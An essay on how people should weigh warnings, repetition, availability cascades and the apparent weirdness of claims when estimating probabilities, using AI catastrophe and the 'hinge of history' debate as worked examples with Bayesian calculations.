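### Do people believe warnings more readily than good news?

Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, worded each of ten facts in two ways, as a hazard and as a benefit. A made-up example would be "3% of patients suffer complications from this operation" and "97% of patients have this operation without complications". Each participant saw only one version of each fact and rated how likely it was to be true on a scale from 1 to 7. Among 202 Americans, the average rating was 4.74 for hazards and 4.34 for benefits. In a repeat with 977 people, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16.

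Like Harris and colleagues in their work on severe outcomes, Fessler and colleagues base their explanation on some errors doing more harm than others, but they think the response evolved. Someone who wrongly doubts that a plant is poisonous may die, while someone who wrongly believes it only misses a meal. With benefits, neither kind of mistake is consistently worse.

Although the two versions of a fact are logically equivalent, the difference may not be a bias. As the researchers acknowledge, people who hear about a hazard may reasonably assume that the speaker has a reason to warn them. The participants also judged whether a statement was true, not how likely the hazard was to harm anyone.

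If people believe and remember warnings more readily, warnings should be common among the stories that survive many retellings. Fessler and colleagues had seven students classify 220 urban legends from the internet. The students identified a hazard in 78% of their 1,540 judgments and a benefit in 24% (a legend could contain both). For 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, the figures were 62% and 42%. These counts can't separate the effect of belief from the effects of attention and memory, because a frightening legend could survive by being memorable even if few people believed it.

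### Does repetition make absurd claims believable?

An idea that spreads widely reaches the same people again and again. People tend to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. According to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, researchers have found the effect in people aged 5 to 80, and with rumours and marketing claims as well as trivia.

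Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* that repeating a claim made it seem more accurate even if it was only slightly plausible. Repetition had no effect on entirely implausible statements, such as "The Earth is a perfect square".

However, a true-or-false question may be too crude to detect the effect. Suppose that repetition raises confidence in any statement by two points out of 100. Someone who goes from 49 to 51 will change their answer from "false" to "true", but someone who goes from 1 to 3 will still answer "false". In an experiment with 503 people and 80 statements, participants judged 52% of repeated statements true, compared with 48% of new ones. The effect was largest for statements that about half of the participants believed. A simulation that assumed repetition raises confidence equally for all statements produced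 the same pattern.

Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, used a finer scale, from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). They showed 232 people eight absurd statements five times each, then asked them to rate these and eight new ones. One of the statements was "Elephants run faster than cheetahs". The average rating was −43.57 for new statements and −41.21 for repeated ones. Only 53% of participants rated the repeated statements as truer, and 28% rated them as less true.

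Conspiracy theories are closer to the claims that worry people outside the laboratory. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) matched 36 conspiracy theories with 36 equally plausible false trivia statements. On a scale from 1 to 6, one repetition raised the average truth rating from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy theories and from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia. The increases did not differ significantly in the main analysis, though in a secondary analysis the effect was slightly smaller for conspiracy theories.

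These changes are small, but a person may hear a popular idea hundreds of times. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the more often people saw a statement, the truer they thought it was. People are also more willing to share statements they have seen before, which could produce a feedback loop. In *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, however, repetition affected sharing less than a tenth as much as whether the statement was true.

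After five exposures, people still rated absurd statements close to "definitely false", so repetition alone is a poor explanation for why someone would come to give an absurd-sounding catastrophe a 20% chance.

### Availability cascades

People who hear a claim repeatedly often hear it from different people, and may treat each one as a new source of evidence. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe how this can make a belief reinforce itself. When some people express a fear, others think of the danger more easily, so more people come to believe in it and talk about it. Others join in to protect their reputations, because doubting a popular fear can make them look callous. Activists, journalists and politicians can start this process deliberately.

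Suppose a woman gives a new chemical a 1% chance of causing cancer. Ten friends then tell her they are worried about it. If each friend had investigated the chemical separately, and each one's worry had a likelihood ratio of 2, the ratios would multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Her estimate would rise from odds of 1:99 to 1,024:99, or 91%. But if all ten friends are repeating the same newspaper article, they provide only one piece of evidence with a ratio of 2, and her estimate should rise to about 2%.

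The debate over recombinant DNA in the 1970s had some features of a cascade. Biologists had learned to combine genes from different organisms, and some worried that altered bacteria could escape and spread disease. In 1974 they called for a pause in certain experiments. The next year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed on precautions that would allow most of the work to resume. By 1976 the fear had reached the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which held public hearings and called a moratorium on the riskier experiments at local universities. In 1977 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into newspaper reports of an orange-eyed creature and a hairy one nine feet tall, and to check whether they were connected to recombinant DNA experiments.

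No epidemic followed. The government began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s, partly because researchers found that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to cause one. But the case is only weak evidence that cascades inflate probability estimates. The warnings began with experts who understood the experiments, so it was reasonable for the public to worry more after hearing them. We also can't tell from the hearings what probability anyone gave to an epidemic, let alone how much of it came from hearing the same fear repeated.

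### The optimizer's curse

Even without a cascade, people can overestimate the most prominent danger simply because they pay attention to the highest estimate. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse.

Suppose that five risks each have a true probability of 5%. A researcher studies each one and is equally likely to arrive at an estimate of 2%, 5% or 8%. The estimates are right on average, so the researcher is not biased. But there is an 87% chance that at least one of the five will be 8%, because the chance that none of them will be is only (2/3)⁵, or 13%. The average of the highest estimate is:

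**0.868 × 8% + 0.128 × 5% + 0.004 × 2% = 7.6%**

A newspaper that reports only the highest estimate will therefore overstate that risk by about half on average, even though the researcher made no systematic error.

The risks that are hardest to study are the most likely to get the highest estimates. Suppose that researchers understand four of the five risks well, and their estimate for each is equally likely to be 4%, 5% or 6%. The fifth is speculative, and its estimate is equally likely to be 0%, 5% or 10%. The speculative risk will get the highest estimate about a third of the time, twice as often as any of the others, and will then nearly always be overestimated by a factor of two. But it will also get an estimate of 0% a third of the time, and people may then forget about it. The curse is therefore a reason to distrust the speculative risks that have become famous and to suspect that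 some obscure ones deserve more attention.

The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, and to move unreliable estimates further. If the true risks and the errors both follow a bell curve, the best correction is:

**corrected estimate = average + (true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)) × (original estimate − average)**

The true variance measures how much the risks really differ, and the error variance measures how unreliable the estimates are. Each is the square of a standard deviation. Suppose the average risk is 5%, the original estimate is 9%, and the true risks have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the errors' standard deviation is also 2 points, the fraction is 4 ÷ (4 + 4), and the corrected estimate is 7%. If it is 4 points, the fraction is 4 ÷ (4 + 16), and the corrected estimate is 5.8%. For a risk such as superintelligence, people disagree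 about both the average and the size of the errors, so the formula shows the direction of the correction better than its size.

### Should people worry more about speculative risks?

Even someone who makes this correction may end up most worried about the risks that are hardest to study. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel considers a person who first hears about a possible threat to human survival and gives it a 10% chance of being a major one. If the person could learn the truth, there would be a 90% chance of finding that the threat isn't major. People stop worrying about most of the threats they can investigate well enough to find out, but their estimate stays at 10% for the rest.

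Garfinkel explains this with two slot machines. Each machine either always pays or never pays, and each has a 10% chance of being the paying kind. A player can't see the payouts. The second machine has no identifying marks, so the player can't learn more about it and its chance stays at 10%. The first has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer, who will probably say that it never pays. If so, the player should prefer the second machine, even though both looked equally good at the start.

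The player's 10% estimate is unbiased. If the player could investigate, the estimate would fall to 0% in nine cases out of ten and rise to 100% in the tenth, which still averages 10%. People who worry about speculative risks could therefore look too worried in most cases once the truth came out, without being too worried on average.

Garfinkel compares AI with climate change. Climate scientists have tested models, records of past temperature changes and precise concepts such as sea level. People who assess the risk from misaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with those of humans) have had to rely on looser concepts such as "intelligence", on analogies with evolution, and on existing AI systems that may be very unlike future ones. So even if the danger were small, it would be hard to become confident that it was. Garfinkel notes that the argument doesn't apply to people who already find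 the case for AI catastrophe nearly decisive.

The argument depends heavily on the starting estimate. One commenter replied that if about 99% of such threats would turn out to have a 1% chance of destroying humanity, and the other 1% were certain to do so, the starting estimate should be about 2%:

**0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% = 2%**

Garfinkel agrees that most proposed threats, such as the collapse of honeybee populations, should start below 1%, and reserves 10% for the few most plausible ones. One of his examples is overpopulation, which many serious people feared in the 1960s and 1970s. He thinks a newcomer could reasonably have given it about a 10% chance of being a major threat, although it turned out not to be one. So a person must first distinguish plausible threats from merely gripping ones, and at that stage could give an interesting threat a 10% chance it doesn't deserve.

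### Does superintelligence appeal to clever people for the wrong reasons?

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, thinks superintelligence has this kind of undeserved appeal. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk, he calls it "the idea that eats smart people". He recalls driving home through dark forests in Vermont while listening to radio interviews with conspiracy theorists, and becoming convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Stories about AI give him the same feeling, so he distrusts it.

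He recommends looking at a strange argument in two ways. Suppose people in robes come to your door and say a UFO will arrive in two years. On the inside view, you judge their arguments, and after an hour you may find you can't answer them. On the outside view, you notice their robes and their remote compound, and conclude that they belong to a cult, however good their arguments sound.

Cegłowski thinks the outside view counts against AI risk. A superintelligence resembles a god, he argues, and offers believers several kinds of immortality, so atheists can enjoy the comforts of religion without having to call it that. It also lets programmers see themselves as the people who will save the world. He calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it is fun to think about and impossible to test. He adds that enthusiasts win credibility from one another by having outlandish ideas.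 (The complaint about testing has aged, since researchers now run many experiments on how AI systems behave, though none of those systems is a superintelligence.)

Even if Cegłowski is right about the idea's appeal, the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream about a snake biting its own tail gave him the ring structure of benzene, but chemists accept the structure because of later evidence. Cegłowski also objects to the idea itself, for example by arguing that an AI might need years of contact with the world to learn, as children do, and those objections have to be judged separately from his point about its appeal.

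An idea's appeal affects how much its popularity should count as evidence. Suppose a man gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance and then learns that many clever people are worried about it. If there were an 80% chance that they would worry when the danger is real and a 20% chance when it is not, the likelihood ratio would be 4, and his estimate should rise to 17%. If the idea is so appealing that they would have a 60% chance of worrying even when the danger is not real, the ratio falls to 1.33, and his estimate should rise only to about 7%. Their worry is then weaker evidence for the danger, but it would be evidence against the danger only if clever people were more likely to worry when the danger is not real than when it is real.

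Steven Pinker makes a broader case against doomsday thinking in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argues that people can imagine endless catastrophes but have only limited money, intelligence and worry to devote to them. He also argues that false alarms can do harm, and blames imagined threats for part of the nuclear arms race and for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He fears that people who think humanity is doomed will stop trying to solve its problems.

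The harm done by false alarms is a reason to be careful about raising alarms, but it doesn't make any particular danger less probable. Pinker's point about invention bears more directly on probability. Humanity can go extinct only once, so if people think of 1,000 ways for it to happen, the average chance that each will be the cause can't be higher than 0.1%. But a few of the 1,000 could account for nearly all of the danger, and the calculation can't show which ones.

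### Dangers that people don't mention

People can also neglect real dangers because those dangers are uninteresting. The good-story bias could affect researchers as well as film audiences, and if it does, nobody may ever try to estimate the probability of a dull catastrophe.

Embarrassment can also lead people to underestimate a strange danger. People who would join a popular panic to protect their reputations may hide an unpopular fear for the same reason. Suppose 100 scientists have studied a danger that sounds like science fiction, and 40 of them think it is serious. If 30 of those 40 keep quiet because they expect ridicule, while the 60 who dismiss the danger speak freely, the public will hear 10 warnings and 60 dismissals. Only one in seven scientists will appear to be worried, when the true figure is two in five.

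Cegłowski describes a group in which strange ideas earn respect instead. The same scientist could face both pressures, and might exaggerate the danger at a meeting of people worried about AI but say nothing about it to colleagues in a physics department. An outsider who wants to use scientists' opinions as evidence would do better to survey them anonymously, including those who have never spoken publicly about the danger.

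## Is the weirdness of a claim evidence against it?

Scientists may keep quiet about a danger that sounds like science fiction because they expect people to laugh. Laughing would be reasonable if claims that sound like science fiction were false much more often than other claims. Under Bayes' rule, weirdness is evidence against a claim if true claims sound weird less often than false claims of the same kind, so that the likelihood ratio is below 1.

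Suppose that 100 of 1,000 bold predictions about technology are true. If 30% of the true predictions and 60% of the false ones sound weird, then 30 of the weird predictions are true and 540 are false. Someone who knew only that a prediction came from this collection would give it a 10% chance of being true. They should lower that estimate to 30 in 570, or 5.3%, if they notice that the prediction sounds weird. The likelihood ratio is 30% ÷ 60%, or one half.

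Suppose that 55% of the true predictions sound weird instead of 30%. The collection then has 55 weird predictions that are true and the same 540 that are false, so the estimate falls only to 9.2%. Listeners might feel just as much disbelief as before, but it would be very weak evidence that a prediction is false.

People often defend their disbelief by pointing out that most weird predictions fail, without checking how often normal-sounding predictions fail. In the first case, 95% of the weird predictions are false, but so are 84% of the normal-sounding ones (360 out of 430).

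The weirdness of a claim is therefore stronger evidence against it in domains where people's intuitions are more accurate. A chess grandmaster who finds a move weird has usually seen many similar moves fail. A beginner finds brilliant moves and blunders equally weird, so the beginner's reaction has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Most adults judge a neighbour's excuse or a suspiciously cheap holiday more like the grandmaster, because they have learned from past mistakes, but nobody has had that kind of practice with superintelligence.

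Intuition is also unreliable for very large and very small numbers. McMahon argues in *Carl Sagan was wrong* that modern science is full of bizarre and counterintuitive ideas, and begins with the popular claim that every minute you inhale a few of the molecules Julius Caesar breathed out as he died. His last breath contained about 10²² molecules, and the atmosphere contains about 10⁴⁴. If the air has mixed evenly since then, one molecule in every 10²² comes from that breath, so each of your breaths should contain about one of them. Once you have done this calculation, you no longer need to consider how absurd the claim feels.

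*Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* quotes Yudkowsky making the same point. Nearly everything people let go of falls, so a rising object seems absurd, but anyone who can calculate the motion of a helium balloon should trust the calculation. He also warns against relying on surface impressions where the surface changes quickly, as daily life does over fifty years. Deeper regularities last longer. Many events of the 20th century would have seemed absurd in the 19th, but as far as anyone knows, none of them broke the law of conservation of energy. Conflicting with that law is therefore much stronger evidence against a prediction than sounding silly.

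### Counting weirdness twice

If weirdness is evidence against a claim, a forecaster should count it only once. In the first case above, the likelihood ratio was one half. She could start with the 10% of bold predictions that come true, halve the odds from 1:9 to 1:18 because this one sounds weird, and correctly arrive at 5.3%. She could also look up how often weird-sounding predictions come true, which would correctly give her the same 5.3%. But that figure already accounts for the weirdness, so if she looks it up and then halves the odds to 1:36, she counts the weirdness twice and her estimate falls to 2.7%.

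If she then hears that an engineer has dismissed the prediction, she may halve the odds again, to 1:72. If the engineer checked the design and found a fault, the dismissal is new evidence. If the engineer only heard a summary and found it weird, the dismissal is new evidence only to the extent that the engineer's intuition is better than hers. Otherwise, she has counted the same reaction three times in reaching her estimate of 1.4%.

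The mistake is harder to notice when people use words instead of numbers. A man may start with a very low estimate because a claim is outlandish, then add that it sounds like the plot of a film, and think he has given two reasons to doubt it. Similarly, someone may find an engine that runs forever without fuel absurd because it would break the law of conservation of energy. The law is an excellent reason to doubt the engine, but the feeling of absurdity comes from knowing the law, so it isn't additional evidence.

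### Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". He used it in a 1979 book, mostly while discussing paranormal claims such as levitation and razor blades that stay sharp inside pyramids. *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012) notes that many people trace the slogan to the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, and a few to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and the philosopher David Hume. *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016) also covers its history and complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary".

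The idea grew out of 18th-century arguments about miracles. In 1740, the Anglican writer Arthur Ashley Sykes said that reports of extraordinary facts lose credibility if they come without "extraordinary proof". He still believed in the Bible's miracles because he thought fulfilled prophecies supplied that proof. Hume, writing in 1748, was less willing to accept miracles. He weighed two sets of experiences against each other. If someone reports that a piece of lead stayed in the air when released, we have to weigh that report against all the occasions on which people have seen lead fall.

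Laplace gave the idea a mathematical form. He called an event extraordinary if it belongs to a class with very few members, such as drawing the only black ball from an urn that also holds 999,999 white ones. Suppose a witness names the wrong colour once in every 1,000 draws. In a million draws, the black ball should come up about once, and the witness will wrongly call about 1,000 white balls black. Only about one in 1,001 reports of a black ball is therefore true, even though the witness is right 99.9% of the time.

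The report is more likely true than false only if the witness makes fewer than one mistake in a million. This gives the slogan an exact meaning. The odds against the black ball are about a million to one, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of more than a million to make it probable that the black ball was drawn.

Truzzi used "extraordinary" for something people don't expect, and admitted that this depends on their experience. Deming's example is a person who has always lived in the tropics and hears that water can turn solid. Under Truzzi's definition, following the slogan means requiring more evidence whenever a claim surprises the listener, which assumes that surprise is a good guide to probability. Laplace's definition doesn't depend on that assumption. But a claim about a new technology doesn't have known odds, as a draw from an urn does, so people who want to use his definition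 may quietly fall back on their surprise.

Deming thinks that only Hume's definition works. On his reading, a claim is extraordinary if a massive number of observations contradict exactly that claim, and extraordinary evidence means an even larger number of observations in its favour. If people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one sightings to establish that it floats. A claim isn't extraordinary just because it is new or most experts reject it. People had seen countless heavy objects fall before anyone built an aeroplane, but those objects had no wings or engines, so their falling didn't contradict the claim that an aeroplane could fly. Deming also defends geologists who proposed in 2007 that a comet or asteroid struck North America about 12,900 years ago. They had found glass spherules and unusual amounts of iridium in sediment of that age, and he objects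 that critics called the idea extraordinary instead of properly weighing this evidence.

He is right that people misuse the word, but one problem with his own definition is that observations don't all count equally. A single floating piece of lead, examined by hostile experts under controlled conditions, would be better evidence than a million rumours. Larmer, who also writes about Hume and miracles, judges extraordinary evidence by its strength, which includes quality as well as quantity.

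Deming also ignores evidence from similar cases. He says that a report of cold fusion (nuclear fusion near room temperature) would be extraordinary only if many identical experiments had failed. If any detail of the experiment is new, he counts the evidence as one to zero in favour. By that standard, a claim to have built a perpetual motion machine would be ordinary if the machine had a new arrangement of wheels. Physicists rightly doubt such claims because of what they have learned from other machines.

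McMahon, in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (a chapter that shares its title with Deming's paper), takes a position between these two. He accepts the slogan for claims we know to be highly improbable or contrary to well-supported science, but thinks it irrational to apply it to everything people call extraordinary. His position fits the likelihood ratio better than surprise or a count of sightings does. It leaves out many claims about the future, though, because well-supported science neither contradicts them nor establishes how probable they are.

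### When every answer sounds bizarre

Philosophers have argued about strange claims that no experiment can settle. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), David Lewis argued that every way a world could be is a way that some world really is. On his view, there are worlds where donkeys talk, and those donkeys are as real as ours. Many people responded with what he called an incredulous stare instead of an argument.

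Lewis took the stare seriously. He admitted that his theory disagreed with common sense to an extreme extent, and he counted this against it because he thought people should be reluctant to give up beliefs they already hold. But he thought the theory's benefits outweighed this disadvantage. For example, it explains what makes it true that a donkey could have talked, namely that in some world a donkey does.

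The incredulous stare seems to be weak evidence about whether Lewis's worlds exist. Those worlds have no causal contact with ours, so they can't have influenced anyone's intuitions. People would stare just as incredulously if he were right, so their reaction has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A better reason to doubt him is the enormous number of unseen things we would have to accept if we adopted his theory. Someone who starts with a low estimate for that reason shouldn't lower it again because the theory is hard to believe.

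Schwitzgebel argues that on some questions every serious answer is bizarre. His main example is the relation between mind and matter. If the mind is purely physical, a large enough group of people, organised in the right way, might have a mind of its own, and he argues that materialists should take seriously the possibility that the United States is conscious. If people have immaterial souls, then either a sharp line somewhere between humans and worms separates animals with souls from those without, or souls come in degrees. If only minds exist, then mountains depend on minds. Schwitzgebel thinks common sense contradicts itself about these matters, so no consistent theory could respect all of it.

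If Schwitzgebel is right that the true theory of mind will sound bizarre, the mere fact that a theory sounds bizarre can't help us choose. Suppose someone gives three theories probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and is sure that whichever one is true will sound bizarre. Learning that the first theory sounds bizarre doesn't change these probabilities, because the other two do too. Bizarreness could still matter if one theory were much more bizarre than the others. The argument also works only if the list leaves out no sensible alternative. Schwitzgebel defends this partly on the grounds that he finds no well-developed theory of mind in the history of philosophy that fits common sense, but somebody may yet produce one.

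#### Are all views of humanity's future wild?

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a similar argument about the next few thousand centuries. He thinks there is a good chance that advanced AI will cause an explosion in productivity by 2100, and that humans or their digital descendants could begin to spread through the galaxy soon afterwards. He says this view sounded so wild to him that he doubted the arguments for it for years. If it is true, people alive today are among the first of an enormous number of people, and live at the start of the short period in which an almost lifeless galaxy is settled.

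Karnofsky compares his view with two that sound more sober. A "conservative" might expect the same expansion to begin in 500 years, or even in 100,000. But on a chart of the galaxy's history, which covers billions of years, either date is less than a pixel from Karnofsky's, and we would still live at an extremely unusual time. A "sceptic" might think the expansion will never happen. Karnofsky thinks this is more likely than not, but says near-certainty about it would require wild confidence about the limits of technology, the choices of all future people, or human extinction.

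Karnofsky attributes the strangeness to our situation, in which the galaxy looks empty and expansion looks feasible. He would find it less strange to live in a crowded galaxy, or in a world where space travel and computers seemed impossible.

This is a good reply to someone who is certain that humans will never settle other stars because the idea sounds absurd. But the three views are wild in different ways. Karnofsky's view is wild because of what would happen if it were true. The sceptic's view is wild only if the sceptic is nearly certain, so a sceptic who gave expansion a 20% chance would not hold a wild view.

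The argument also gives little support to the claim that this century is special. If we knew that the expansion would begin within 100,000 years, and every century were equally likely, the chance that it would begin in this one would be 0.1%. Dates that look identical on a chart of the galaxy's history can be very different for someone deciding what to do in the next 50 years, and Karnofsky agrees that the conservative view is less urgent for people alive now.

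### Could we be living at the most influential time in history?

Karnofsky imagines readers thinking that he is more likely to have delusions of grandeur than to live at such a significant time. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill quantifies that suspicion. He measures people's influence by the good they could expect to do if they spent a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it. He then asks whether we are among the million most influential people who will ever live, assuming that humanity has a vast future.

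MacAskill begins by treating each of us as a random pick from everyone who will ever live, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. Similarly, if you know only that someone lives in Scotland, you should give them a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people there. If humans settle even 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people to come, and the chance that any one of us is among the million most influential would be one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance would be 1 in 100 million.

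Someone would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 10 million to raise a probability from 1 in 100 million to 10%. According to MacAskill, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a ratio of about 3. He doubts that informal arguments about AI and extinction could be millions of times stronger than that.

A low starting probability can't support this argument by itself, because ordinary observations often have enormous likelihood ratios. The chance of dealing any particular sequence from a shuffled pack of cards is about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet you are right to believe what you see. MacAskill answers that some unlikely claims are also fishy. If the cards came out in perfect order, you would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. Even if the chance of a forgotten shuffle were only 1 in 1,000, it would be a far better explanation than a 1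 in 10⁶⁸ coincidence. A jumbled sequence doesn't raise this suspicion because no rival explanation makes that particular sequence more likely.

People may think they are living at the most influential time in history only because they have reasoned badly. MacAskill points out that we see the importance of present events more easily than that of past or future ones. He also admits that people like him, who want the world to do more about the risk of extinction, may be biased towards arguments that the risk is high. He quotes the philosopher Li Si, who more than 2,000 years ago urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

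MacAskill's 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* puts numbers on this suspicion. He assumes that people at the most influential time would certainly see apparent evidence of it. But people at other times might see such evidence too, such as during the Reformation or the world wars. If that happens in one ordinary century in 100, the likelihood ratio is 100, and an estimate that started at 1 in 100,000 would rise to about 1 in 1,000. After adding other considerations, he estimated the probability at between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable".

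MacAskill's argument uses our suspicious good fortune in two places without counting the claim's weirdness twice. The number of people sets the starting probability, and the suspiciousness affects the estimate of how often people would see such evidence if the claim were false. Lowering the final answer again because the claim sounds grandiose would be double counting.

#### Is the starting probability too low?

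The philosopher Toby Ord replied in a comment on the post that MacAskill's conclusion depends mostly on the choice of starting probability. MacAskill gives every century the same chance of being the most influential. Ord thinks earlier centuries should get a higher chance, because some pivotal events can happen only once. If humanity dies out or some group locks in its values forever, nothing as important can happen later.

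Ord uses a rule from Laplace for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. If n periods have gone by without the event, the rule gives:

**chance that it happens in the next period = 1 ÷ (n + 2)**

Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century would be 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers to measure time by the number of lives, because far more people live in a modern century than in an ancient one. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% with a slightly different version of the rule. Either figure is thousands of times higher than 1 in 100,000, and moderate evidence could push it above 10%.

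MacAskill objects that the same rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. The first person who ever lived would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even while knowing that billions of people would follow. The answer also depends on when we start counting, since there have been far fewer centuries since the industrial revolution than since the first mammals. The rule implies, too, that the most influential time has probably passed, because before any of those 2,000 centuries began, it would have given only a 1 in 2,001 chance that they would all pass without a pivotal event.

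Ord and MacAskill are partly answering different questions, though. Ord estimates the chance that a pivotal event will happen soon, and MacAskill estimates the chance that we are the people with the most influence. Someone has to be the most influential person ever, but a pivotal event may never happen. It could also happen this century without anyone alive being able to change the outcome.

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects to the assumption of a vast future in MacAskill's version of the claim that this time is decisive. If we knew that version was true, we would also know that humanity will survive for a very long time, so we would have no urgent reason to prevent extinction. But many people think this time is decisive because humanity might soon go extinct.

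Without that assumption, we have to average over short and long futures, and it is easy to do this wrongly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity has one century left and a 50% chance that it has a million. On average, it has about 500,000 centuries left, so this century might seem to have a 1 in 500,000 chance of being the most influential of them. But if there is only one century left, this century is certain to be the most influential of those remaining. The correct calculation is:

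**0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = just over 50%**

Mogensen applies this to people. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive when he wrote are the last, then the chance of being among the million most influential people alive or still to come is at least 0.1 × (1 million ÷ 7.7 billion), or about 1 in 77,000. That is small, but more than ten trillion times larger than one in a million trillion. Nearly all of this probability comes from futures in which humanity ends soon, leaving few later people to compete for a place in the top million. The result is still meaningful, because those are the futures that people who worry about extinction want to prevent.

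#### What follows from being early?

We also know that if humanity has a vast future, we are among its very first members. Being this early is as improbable for a random person as being among the most influential. A forum comment titled *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)* shows how these two improbabilities can cancel out.

Suppose that N people will ever live. For a random person, the chance of being among the 10 billion most influential is 10 billion ÷ N, and the chance of being among the 100 billion earliest is 100 billion ÷ N. Both are tiny if N is huge. But if all 10 billion of the most influential people are also among the earliest, an early person has a 10% chance of being one of them. If only 1% of them are early, the chance is 0.1%. The chance for an early person therefore depends on the share of the most influential people who are early, not on N. According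 to the comment, that share may not be much easier to guess than the answer to the original question.

MacAskill agrees that our position is unusual in ways that matter. Everyone lives on one planet, so a single group can affect all of humanity, and the world economy is growing at a rate that can't last. Even 2% annual growth would, after 10,000 years, produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. He says that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of such fast growth, we should give at least a 10% chance to living in the most influential 10,000 years. But dividing that 10% equally among the period's 100 centuries would give this century 0.1%, the bottom of MacAskill's own range.

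Earliness can go into the starting probability, as Ord prefers, or count as evidence afterwards. According to the forum comment, the choice shouldn't matter if we do things right. Someone who did both would count earliness twice and get an estimate that was too high.

The apparent coincidence of living at the most influential time is therefore some evidence against the claim that we do, but nobody has shown how strong that evidence is. A reader who accepts Ord's starting point can reasonably end up above 10%, while one who accepts MacAskill's will probably stay below 1%. Readers can't tell which starting point is right from how unbelievable the claim feels.

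### Can anyone do without a sense of the absurd?

Arguments that avoid any appeal to absurdity are harder to find than one might expect. Scott Alexander had made fun of a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. When a reader asked whether he was relying on the absurdity heuristic, he tried to find a better argument in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He could calculate that the building would cost ten times its budget, but that assumes the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check other Saudi construction projects, but he would still be assuming that the Saudis had no amazing secret building methods, and his only objection to the idea of such methods would be that it is absurd.

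Every argument has to stop somewhere, and Alexander thinks that in conversation it can stop at the first assumption everybody accepts. This doesn't excuse laughing at a claim while others are seriously disputing it. As a young man, he looked for answers to a book that cited studies of extrasensory perception, and found sceptics who only mocked it. Someone thinking alone has nobody to point out which assumption to check, and Alexander admits he has no great answer to this. One of his suggestions is to ask why a claim came to your attention. The Saudi plan deserved some thought because a government proposed to spend $500 billion on it. Alexander could dismiss it only after explaining why a government might back a bad idea. His explanation was that the king is a megalomaniac whom people are afraid to contradict.

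A sense of absurdity may be a good enough reason to think a claim unlikely, but it can't justify an extremely low probability. In 2015, Alexander criticised people who gave dangerous AI, or even human-level AI, a one-in-a-million chance of arriving within a century. He argued that to deserve that much confidence, they would have to be able to make a million similar predictions about technology and get only one wrong. In experiments with true-or-false trivia questions, people who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million are wrong about 5% of the time.

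Some one-in-a-million estimates are well supported. Asteroids large enough to devastate all life on Earth hit about once in 100 million years, so the chance of such a hit in any given century is about one in a million. Similarly, we can work out a lottery ticket's chance of winning by counting the tickets. We have no such record or count for new technologies, and it is easy to overlook a way they could arrive. Alexander gives the example of genetic engineering, which might produce people far cleverer than anyone alive, who might then build human-level AI. If each step has only a 1% chance, this route alone has a chance of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the critics' one-in-a-million figure for all routes together.

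The argument for the tiny number might also contain a mistake. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it does, and that a person would give the event a 5% chance without the argument. Then the estimate can't be lower than 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000, however small a number the argument produces.

Some absurd claims still deserve less than a 1 in 2,000 chance. If someone predicts, with no evidence, that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, a one-in-a-million estimate is right, because 999,999 other numbers are just as likely. A very specific invented catastrophe is similar, because people could invent countless others with equally little support. A small probability is right in these cases because there are so many alternatives, and it would still be right if the claim sounded normal.

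## How have strange-sounding predictions turned out?

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky claimed that over the last few centuries, people who dismissed possible futures as absurd would have done better to say "I don't know" and spread probability evenly over the possible answers ("maximum entropy").

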